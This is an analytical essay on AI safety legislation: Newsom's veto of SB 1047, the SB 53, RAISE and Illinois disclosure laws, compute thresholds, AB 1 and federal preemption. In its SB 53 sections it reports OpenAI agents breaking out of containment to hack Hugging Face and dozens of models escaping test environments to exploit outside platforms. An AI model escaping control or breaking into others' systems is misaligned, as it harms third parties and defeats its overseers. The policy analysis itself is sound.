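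| A new regulator will have too much discretion | A Frontier Model Division | An existing agency does a shorter list of jobs, under a nine-member board |
| Developers can't specify every test before training | A list of specific tests before training | A record of specific tests before release |
| Price rules have nothing to do with catastrophes | Uniform public prices for models and computing | No price rules |

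Some changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have had to publish their frameworks and audit reports instead of sending them only to the state. The audit rules became binding, with penalties for auditors who lied, and audits would have started in 2026, two years earlier than in the June committee version. The bill had always excluded harms from information that was already public, but the August text limited this exclusion to information an ordinary person could reasonably find. Harm from a weapon that a model pieced together from obscure virology papers would no longer have been excluded.

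The $10 million minimum also seems to have left a gap, because the final definition of a "covered model derivative", read literally, leaves out a copy that someone fine-tunes for less. A criminal who wanted to strip the safeguards from an open model would probably spend far less. The bill still required the original developer to test how such modifications might make its model dangerous, so a court might have read the definition more broadly.

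### How supporters and opponents weighed the amended bill

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. It described the bill as it then stood as halfway between the original and its own proposal. The letter comes closer than any other to estimating the bill's net effect.

It listed three benefits. Companies would have to adopt a safety framework and be honest about it. At the time, some had no framework, and nothing stopped the others from making misleading statements about theirs. Liability would depend partly on the quality of the framework, which would reward companies for writing one that works. Companies would also have a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk as well as in capability.

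Anthropic's remaining worries were about how officials would use the bill. Mandatory audits might drift away from the main safety questions, the attorney general might overreach with injunctions, and a 72-hour deadline could distract staff dealing with an incident. Anthropic also thought that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the regulation of catastrophic risk, which counts against a bill under B (better laws blocked) in the net-effect formula. It expected these burdens to be manageable if the state was careful. Anthropic already had the kind of framework the bill required, so the bill would have burdened it less than a rival without one.

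OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter dated the same day. It argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks as a matter of national security, that states would compete with those agencies for scarce experts, and that companies and engineers might leave California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that the letter did not criticise a single provision. He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to the state's role in enforcement but not to safety frameworks, audits or shutdown as such.

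Much of the disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic was about what rules would exist without the bill. OpenAI pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, voluntary commitments and bills in Congress. Anthropic agreed that federal rules might be best in theory, but it expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. Anthropic's forecast about federal rules proved more accurate over the following year. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Congress had passed no equivalent of SB 1047 by the time California adopted a successor that September.

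The amendments did not win over the open-model developers. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla still warned Newsom of serious harm to open source. Meta, the largest American company releasing open models, had earlier complained of having to meet "standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that many startups can't afford to train a model, so they build on one whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) a larger company has released. If the risk of liability led Meta to stop releasing weights, those startups would lose the models they build on.

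I think this was the strongest objection to survive the amendments. The shutdown clause no longer covered copies held by other people, but developers still had a duty of reasonable care over what those copies might do. A company that has published a model's weights can't fix a dangerous flaw in every copy, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. The bill therefore put more pressure on open releases, which was right if they are riskier. Whether that was worth the loss to startups and researchers depends on how much danger the next generation of open models would have added, and nobody knew that in 2024.

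Some members of Congress from California also thought the amendments were insufficient. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the new text was clearer and more flexible but still saw "substantial problems" in its basic design. Among the bill's supporters, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, had called it the "bare minimum" even before the August changes. On a Lawfare podcast, the law professor Kevin Frazier described the bill as a litmus test for belonging to the AI safety community, so lists of supporters and opponents are a poor guide to the merits of its clauses.

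The companies gave no dollar figure for compliance in their letters. Suppose that five developers would each have spent $10 million a year, for a total of $50 million. To justify that cost by preventing a disaster with $500 million in damage, the bill's minimum, the bill would have had to cut the yearly probability of such a disaster by 10 percentage points, which is hard to believe. The case for the bill rested on much larger disasters. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points would be enough to break even.

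### Newsom's reasons

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected to the bill's scope. He argued that it selected models by their size and cost, though a small specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, or more so. He also said it ignored how people used a model, so it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and he warned against curtailing innovation.

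Newsom was right that the bill couldn't have covered cheap models. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum training cost. The bill was this narrow partly because it had been amended to answer critics. The original version would have covered some cheaper models of equal capability. Exempting small models to protect startups can therefore expose a legislature to the criticism that its bill is too narrow.

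The point about basic functions is weaker. A model that writes recipes for one customer can help another attack a power grid. The bill's main duties applied to the model, so each additional harmless use would have added little burden. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi argued that developers have to make a system safe during development, because they can't enforce restrictions on what users later do with an unsafe one.

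### What would make false assurance worse than no rule

Newsom did not say who would feel falsely secure or what they would stop doing as a result. False assurance would have made the bill worse than no bill only if the resulting harm and the bill's other drawbacks had together outweighed its benefits.

Suppose, for illustration, that the largest models have a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster and smaller ones 0.2%, and that the bill cuts the risk from the largest by a tenth, or 0.1 percentage points. Leaving compliance costs aside, the bill would do more harm than good only if false assurance raised the risk from smaller models by more than half, from 0.2% to above 0.3%. If smaller models were as dangerous as the largest, an increase of just over a tenth would be enough. Newsom's argument therefore depends heavily on his prediction about small models, which was reasonable but which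 he did not support with evidence.

It is also hard to identify which precautions people would drop. Ordinary people take few precautions against an engineered virus to begin with. Developers of smaller models might treat their exemption as a sign that their products were safe, but existing liability law would still apply to them. Large developers might do only what their framework listed. The bill partly guarded against this by making them report to the attorney general every year on the risk that following the framework would not be enough, but it didn't require anyone to publish the report.

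Legislators are the most likely to be falsely reassured. They might think they had dealt with catastrophic risk and ignore proposals to cover smaller models. This lock-in could do real damage, but the same objection applies to any law that covers part of a problem. Newsom noted in the veto message that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, and each of those also did not address most of the danger.

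### Evidence from medicine bottles and cars

Economists have looked for this effect in older safety rules, and the study closest to Newsom's argument is W. Kip Viscusi's *The Lulling Effect* (1984). In 1972 the US government began to require child-resistant caps on aspirin. Viscusi found no clear fall in aspirin poisonings that the caps could explain, and he found more poisonings than expected from painkillers that did not yet need such caps. He estimated about 3,500 extra child poisonings a year from painkillers. He attributed them to parents becoming less careful with medicines in general, and to some leaving the awkward caps off altogether.

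If Viscusi was right, a rule for one product made people careless with another that it didn't cover, as Newsom feared would happen with small AI models. Later studies of deaths are more favourable to the caps. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency that enforces the rule, estimated in *The Effectiveness of Child-Resistant Packaging for Aspirin* (2002) that they had cut the rate of child deaths from aspirin by about a third. In an earlier study of prescription drugs, he estimated a 45% reduction, or roughly 460 fewer child deaths between 1974 and 1992. Neither result rules out some carelessness with other bottles, but both make it hard to argue that the caps did no good.

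Research on cars has followed a similar pattern. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman studied seat belts, padded dashboards and other devices the US government had required since the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman concluded that changes in behaviour had cancelled almost all of this benefit. His data over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians were killed, as one would expect if drivers felt safer and drove faster.

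Later studies have mostly found a smaller offset, or none. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, compared US states as they adopted seat belt laws. It found that the laws reduced deaths, and it found no significant evidence that belted drivers became more careless. But Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering (2006) studied drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, apparently because people drove faster when they had them.

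Even Peltzman's result isn't really false assurance. A driver who speeds up because the car protects them better may understand the danger correctly and get a quicker journey in return. The driver's reduced care still counts under R when it kills a pedestrian, but honest labelling wouldn't prevent that reduction in care.

The drivers and parents in these studies also controlled the danger directly and could become less careful within minutes of feeling safer, whereas developers and the state hold most of the control over a catastrophic AI risk. None of this research measures how people respond to AI laws, but it suggests that changed behaviour often cancels part of a rule's benefit and seldom outweighs it. Newsom gave no reason to expect SB 1047 to be an exception. His argument was a better case for telling the public plainly what the bill left out, or for adding duties for dangerous small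 models, than for having no rule.

### What the veto bought and what it cost

The veto spared developers the cost of compliance and removed the bill's threat to open releases. It also avoided a lawsuit. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states. If a court would have suspended the law on those grounds, California lost less from the veto than it appears.

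On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state work on rules for AI, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Ball still thought the bill was sweeping and tried to do too much. After the veto, he expected more attempts to over-regulate and worried that AI regulation might become a partisan cause, according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute's summary of his response.

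SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to the bill, was less divisive. The Senate voted 37 to 0 for it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. A CalMatters transcript shows that Wiener recalled the veto message when he presented SB 53 to the committee. The veto may have helped build agreement on SB 53, though a year of public debate and faster AI progress might have built it anyway.

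In return, California went through 2025 without the duties in SB 1047. The loss that year was smaller than losing everything in the bill, because audits and the main penalties would have started only in 2026 and most leading developers already had safety frameworks. In 2025 the state mainly gave up a legal duty for developers to be honest about those frameworks, whistleblower protections, prompt incident reports and the chance of an injunction. From 2026 it also lacked the mandatory audits and the duty of reasonable care, which SB 53 left out, although stronger proposals returned to the legislature that year.

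Calvin, in a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety. OpenAI had predicted that signing the bill would drive engineers out of the state. Both claims are conjectures about a law that never took effect. No disaster on the scale of the bill's critical harms is publicly known to have happened in the year after the veto, but a year without one would be likely even if the risk were serious. Nobody knows which incidents the bill would have prevented, or which open models companies would have withheld because of it.

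## The disclosure laws that followed in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires much less of developers than the bill he had vetoed. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, follow what they publish, and report serious safety incidents to the state, but the law doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026), so few large developers can avoid all three laws.

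### What the three laws require

The statutes share most of their definitions. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train one. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

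A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects the model's weights, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold only has to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Because the threshold depends on revenue, a startup that has raised billions from investors but sells little doesn't need a safety framework, no matter how powerful its model is.

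All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The damage threshold is twice that in SB 1047.

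| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, final text 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
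| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, with fees | Every year, with fees |
| Whistleblower clause | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic in the framework. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which leaves less room for generalities. Large developers in both states must send officials regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. In California a developer can choose a reasonable schedule and inform the state, while in New York the state must agree to the schedule.

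New York's regulator also has more power than California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write regulations under the act "as needed", and that large developers pay the office's running costs. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office could use this power to demand more information after an incident. California gave its agency no comparable power, so closing most gaps there requires another bill.

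New York's law will start a year after California's, so its main additional effects will be faster incident reports, the new office and more detail. Both the added effect and the extra cost are smaller than if New York had acted alone. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply in California and New York to need "only modest adjustments" for most of the Illinois law.

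Illinois is the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that qualified auditors may be scarce, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

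An auditor in Illinois checks whether the company has complied with the act, which includes following the company's own framework, so a company that follows a weak framework could pass. The audit makes it harder for a company to hide that it has broken its framework, but it doesn't strengthen the framework itself.

Illinois also restricted local regulation more broadly than California did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists state preemption of local AI regulation among the law's distinctive features. California's law bars only local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and few cities would have written such rules anyway. A broader bar could do more harm, since cities might want their own rules on ordinary uses of AI that SB 315 doesn't cover.

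### What each state gave up

SB 53 omits SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, ban on releasing a dangerous model, shutdown requirement and audits. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after the tech industry lobbied them.

In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded the bill into a transparency measure based on the advice of experts whom Newsom had convened, according to Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Those experts also recommended independent risk assessment. The bill was later narrowed, and the final law only requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors, so a developer that uses none could apparently comply by saying so. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill prescribes no particular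 standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

In New York, the largest cuts came after the legislature had passed the bill. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless lawmakers replaced the whole text with California's. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, negotiated a compromise.

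The compromise removed a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also removed coverage of distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Lawmakers had already removed audits and whistleblower protections. Bores's office argued that existing New York labour law covered most, if not all, of what the whistleblower clause would have covered. If so, removing the clause made little difference.

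The ban may also have been weaker than it sounds. As MultiState describes it, the ban applied when the developer itself had determined that the risk was unreasonable, so a developer could have complied by never reaching that conclusion. But a company whose own staff had put that conclusion in writing would have faced serious legal trouble for releasing the model anyway. The final law only requires such a company to disclose its assessment.

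Illinois kept the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Its main concession was to let developers wait until 2028 to publish the framework it requires or hire an auditor, which is a long time in a field that changes this quickly.

### The first year of SB 53

Supporters of SB 53 defend it largely as a way to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as an attempt to ease the choice between acting too early and waiting too long by producing information that later laws can use. *Regulating the Frontier* (John Bailey, 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. It is therefore fair to judge the law's first year by what anyone learned from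 it and what companies did differently.

Most of the frameworks would have existed without the law. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that the major developers had already adopted them voluntarily, though not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. Since 1 January 2026, a large developer that breaks its own framework, or misleads the public about following it, can be fined. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

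A company can limit what this covers by keeping some commitments in a separate, voluntary document, as Anthropic did. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as the voluntary document. Two months later it rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped a pledge not to train more powerful models without adequate safeguards, as Time reported. SB 53 didn't prevent that, and it would also have let Anthropic weaken the compliance framework if the company explained why.

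The law also gives companies a reason to be vague, because it punishes broken promises without requiring ambitious ones. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were required only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. SB 53 matters here even if nobody goes to court, because it turned what would have been an argument about a company's good faith into one about whether the company had broken the law.

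Only the attorney general can sue, and Singer and colleagues mention no lawsuit or fine in their summary. A $1 million penalty is also small for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, which takes in more than that in an hour. Such a penalty can deter a company mainly through bad publicity, unless the attorney general counts many violations.

#### The incident that nobody had to report

In 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

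The law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from what the law defines as a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. An agent can therefore break into another company's systems without triggering a report if nobody is hurt and the damage is modest.

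This is a serious flaw in a law meant to gather evidence. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to learn enough from, and an AI system that escapes and does limited damage is also a near miss. SB 1047 would have counted a model acting on its own as an incident if the behavior demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, so it might have covered the hack. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original bill.

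New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their 72-hour deadline wouldn't have helped. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation. Copying a definition avoids that problem and saves companies money, but it also left the same gap in all three states' laws.

The number of incidents developers reported in 2026 is not public. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. The office's first anonymised summary and the attorney general's summary of whistleblower reports are due from January 2027. Officials may have learned something useful from the confidential reports, including the summaries of internal risks, which had no equivalent before the law.

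#### Whistleblowers and costs

SB 53's whistleblower clause protects fewer employees than its reputation suggests. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", whereas SB 1047 would have protected a covered developer's employees generally.

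"Illusion" goes a little too far, because SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which any employee can still use to report a violation. But when a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects a safety researcher who reports it and may not protect an engineer on another team who notices the same thing. Many dangers will be lawful because SB 53 forbids so little. An engineer who wrongly believes the new law covers them could speak up and lose their job, which is a clearer case of false assurance than anything Newsom described in his veto of SB 1047.

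Nobody has published a reliable total for compliance costs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics thought the requirements might unduly burden developers and slow innovation. The law's text gives some reason to doubt that the burden is heavy. Developers can meet the transparency requirement in the technical report they already publish with a model, and no official has to approve a release, so users should face almost no delay.

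If ten developers each spent $3 million a year, the law would cost $30 million a year. To recover that through avoided harm alone, it would have to cut the yearly probability of a $1 billion disaster by 3 percentage points, or of a $100 billion disaster by 0.03 points. The smaller reduction is possible, but the first year offers no direct evidence of it. The stronger argument for the law is that it produces information and makes later laws easier, which are the terms I and L in the net-effect formula.

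### A compute threshold that ages

The threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as in SB 1047, is a proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate as developers get more capability from the same amount of computation. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2024 would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026, far below the threshold.

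Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. On its face, this means that a law covering only models trained with more than 10^26 operations misses much of the frontier.

Whether the laws miss those models depends on which training stages Kaplan's figures cover. Under all three laws, the total includes the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. Suppose the original run took 6 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning another 5 × 10^25. Each stage is below the threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the laws apply. The laws miss those models if Kaplan's figures cover every stage, but some of the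 models may exceed the threshold if the figures cover only the original run. Outsiders can't tell from his statement which models are exempt, and they can't work it out without figures that developers rarely publish.

If Anthropic had trained even one model above the threshold, it would be a frontier developer and the laws would cover it. But most of the duties apply model by model. For a model below the threshold, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to apply its safety framework or publish a risk assessment, and the developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers only frontier models, although general consumer law would still apply.

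Distillation makes this worse, because a developer can train a large model above the threshold, use it to teach a smaller one, and release only the smaller one. The original RAISE bill would have covered the smaller model. None of the final laws expressly covers it, and none makes clear whether the computation used for the large model counts towards the smaller one's total.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many companies, because cheaper computing lets those well behind the frontier cross it. The revenue test exempts many of them from the heavier duties. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado warns that an overly broad definition imposes needless rules on relatively benign models.

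The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had anticipated the problem and proposed regulating large AI companies as entities, as US law does with banks and insurers. SB 53 already does this in one place, its whistleblower chapter, which covers dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Extending the same wording to frameworks and incident reports would have kept Anthropic's smaller models inside the law. That wording would still miss a company that reached the frontier without training a model above 10^26 operations.

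The drafters expected the number to become outdated. By January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. A change that lawmakers pass in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, more than two years after Newsom signed the original law.

### Audits and shutdown return to California

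By the autumn of 2026 Newsom had moved a long way from his veto. In an executive order that September, he convened experts to recommend updates to the state's AI safety laws and asked them to explore how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model. He also told agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws, one creating a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and the other a state registry of AI auditors. The registry might also ease the shortage of auditors that Latham & Watkins expect in Illinois.

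The recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and have a verified way of shutting a model down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

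Several of these proposals go further than SB 1047, which didn't let a state official order a shutdown on the spot.

On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53 along similar lines. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *RTFB* (2026), the bill would add "embedded evaluators" (outside assessors who work inside the developer), provide for emergency shutdown, and strengthen enforcement. It would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and lower the compute threshold to 10^25. The Assembly speaker is a co-author and the state attorney general is a sponsor. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill, assuming lawmakers fix its technical problems.

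AB 1 targets the main weaknesses of the first year. Evaluators inside a company could see whether a vague framework hides poor practice, which outsiders can't tell from the published version. The new threshold is only a temporary fix. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, cutting the threshold tenfold offsets about two years of progress, or about 15 months if it falls sixfold a year.

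AB 1's stricter approach also carries risks that SB 53 mostly avoids. A mistaken shutdown order could cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on a model. Minimum standards could also backfire if the state set them too low, as in the model by Laufer and his colleagues. AB 1 therefore has to reduce risk more than SB 53 does to break even, but it is also more likely to achieve a larger reduction.

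### Did the weak law prepare the way?

AB 1 would amend SB 53, so the older law now looks like a first step. SB 53 gave legislators working definitions, an agency that already receives reports, and a year's experience of what the law lacked. The unreported Hugging Face hack was a failure of SB 53, but a specific one that a legislator could point to and fix. The advocacy group Encode sponsored SB 53, according to a California Legislature (2025) analysis. It is also sponsoring AB 1. Illinois also started from the California template and added audits.

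There is at least as strong a case that events, not the disclosure law, made California's legislators open to stricter regulation. Newsom's office explained the November recommendations by pointing to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, not to anything in the reports that SB 53 requires. Mowshowitz thinks some of the December bills would have been politically unacceptable even a year earlier, and that events changed this. These include SB 27, which would limit how much computing power companies can devote to AI research and development, and SB 11, which would impose a moratorium.

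The drafting didn't depend on SB 53 either. SB 1047 already covered audits, incident reports and shutdown, and Wiener could have reintroduced that text after the hack.

SB 53 seems to have weakened a stronger bill in New York. After Newsom signed SB 53, Hochul could demand California's text as a condition of her signature, and the New York bill lost its release ban and larger fines. This is a harm under B, the blocking of better laws, but its size depends on what she would have done otherwise. Without a California law to copy, she might have accepted more of the original bill, or vetoed it and left New York without a law.

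The incidents are probably why California wants much stricter rules, and SB 53 is probably why the leading proposal is an amendment. If so, SB 53 saved some drafting time and perhaps some argument over definitions. Saving even a month could matter. If the later law turns out to be worth $1 billion a year, having it a month earlier is worth about $83 million, or nearly three years of compliance at the hypothetical rate of $30 million a year. A month's delay would cost the same amount, but there is little sign that SB 53 caused a delay in California, since Newsom ordered the review less than nine months after SB 53 took effect.

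AB 1 was only just introduced, and it may pass in a weaker form or fail. States with no disclosure law will offer a useful comparison, since their legislators have read about the same escapes and hacks. If those states adopt audits and shutdown powers as quickly as California does, SB 53 did little to build political support for these measures.

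## Waiting for a better federal law: the fight over state rules in the United States

California, New York and Illinois passed their disclosure laws over the objection that frontier AI is a matter for Congress. Some objectors wanted catastrophic risks regulated, but thought a federal law would do this better and that states should leave it to Congress. That is a good reason to oppose a state bill only if a federal law is likely to pass and waiting for it does little harm.

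In June 2025 the two sides argued about this in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. They were debating New York's RAISE bill, which still had the release ban and larger fines that lawmakers later gave up to get Governor Hochul's signature.

### The case against New York's bill

The law professor Kevin Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, made four main objections:

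- The fines were the wrong size. A rich company could treat $10 million as a cost of doing business, while a small lab might not survive it.
- The attorney general had too few technical staff and might sue small labs because they would be easier to beat. State judges, who get little training in AI, could turn early mistakes into precedent.
- Nobody had agreed on what counted as "reasonable" protection or "unreasonable" risk, so labs would write ever longer reports that might do little for safety.
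- The bill required yearly independent audits when few people were qualified to do them, and other states might each demand a different audit.

Frazier concluded that bills like RAISE risked doing more harm than good and that the federal government should take the lead. A month earlier, Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, had counted about a thousand AI bills in just over four months, most of them in the states. They wanted Congress to override state AI rules or, if that proved too hard, to impose a "learning period" during which states could add no new ones. They said Congress might later add light federal rules, but that those details mattered less than taking the power away from the states.

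A year earlier, when California was considering SB 1047, Ball and Rozenshtein had made a fuller case in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (2024). They doubted that a state with a $60 billion budget deficit could hire the experts it needed, or that state legislators without access to classified information could weigh safety against national security. Their main objection was that most AI labs are in California, so its legislature would be choosing a level of risk for all Americans, most of whom can't vote there.

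Ball and Rozenshtein proposed to bar states only from regulating how companies develop AI models, which would rule out licences, mandatory technical standards and, in most cases, liability for what users do. States could still regulate many uses of AI, such as job searches and customer service. They conceded that SB 1047 was "a good bet" for anyone convinced that catastrophe was a serious near-term risk and that preventing it was worth the delay to useful AI. But they objected to a single state making that judgement.

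They also rejected the idea of letting states go first and overriding them if the rules became onerous. They argued that companies decide on AI investments years in advance, so even a few years of bad rules might do lasting damage. This argument has some force against a law that exposes developers to large liabilities, but much less against a duty to publish a safety framework, which is unlikely to change data centre plans.

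### When holding out makes sense

Peter Salib (2025) replied to all three writers in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* on 17 June, five days after New York's legislature passed RAISE. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued that many of their criticisms would apply to any law, though he didn't claim they were false. Every statute has some vague terms, every enforcer has limited staff, and any fixed cost weighs more heavily on a small firm. He thought RAISE did well on these points because it exempted companies that spent less than $100 million on training, didn't let private parties sue, and let developers choose their own precautions.

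Salib argued that rejecting such a bill in favour of federal action makes sense only if the critic can describe a better law and has reason to think Congress will offer it. He saw little argument for either point. He thought all four writers would agree that the average AI bill is terrible, so whatever Congress produced would probably be worse than RAISE.

Even if a critic meets both conditions, the state bill may be worth passing, because Congress can override it later. The critic also has to show that passing the state bill makes the federal law less likely. Suppose a state law is worth $60 million a year, and a federal law that would replace it is worth $200 million a year. If the federal law has a 30% chance of passing without the state law, waiting is worth $60 million a year on average, so passing the state law is no worse than waiting, even if it eliminates that chance. If the chance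 is 50%, passing the state law is a mistake only if it cuts the chance to below about 29%.

The state laws probably didn't reduce the chance of a federal one. When two members of the House produced a serious federal draft in 2026, they took some of its disclosure provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53.

The amendments to RAISE also dealt with several of Frazier's objections. They removed the audits and the release ban, along with the ban's vague standard, which was the vaguest in the bill. The new state office should ease the shortage of staff. But the smaller fines made it even easier for a rich company to treat them as a cost of doing business.

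### What Congress did

An attempt to bar state rules was already under way when Salib wrote. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that on 22 May 2025 the House passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The ban came with no federal safety rules.

In the Senate, Republicans tied the ban to federal broadband money, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee co-sponsored a five-year compromise but then turned against it. She said that Congress couldn't stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed protections of its own (Center for American Progress, 2025). The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). In November, Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill (Bullock,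 2025), but that failed too.

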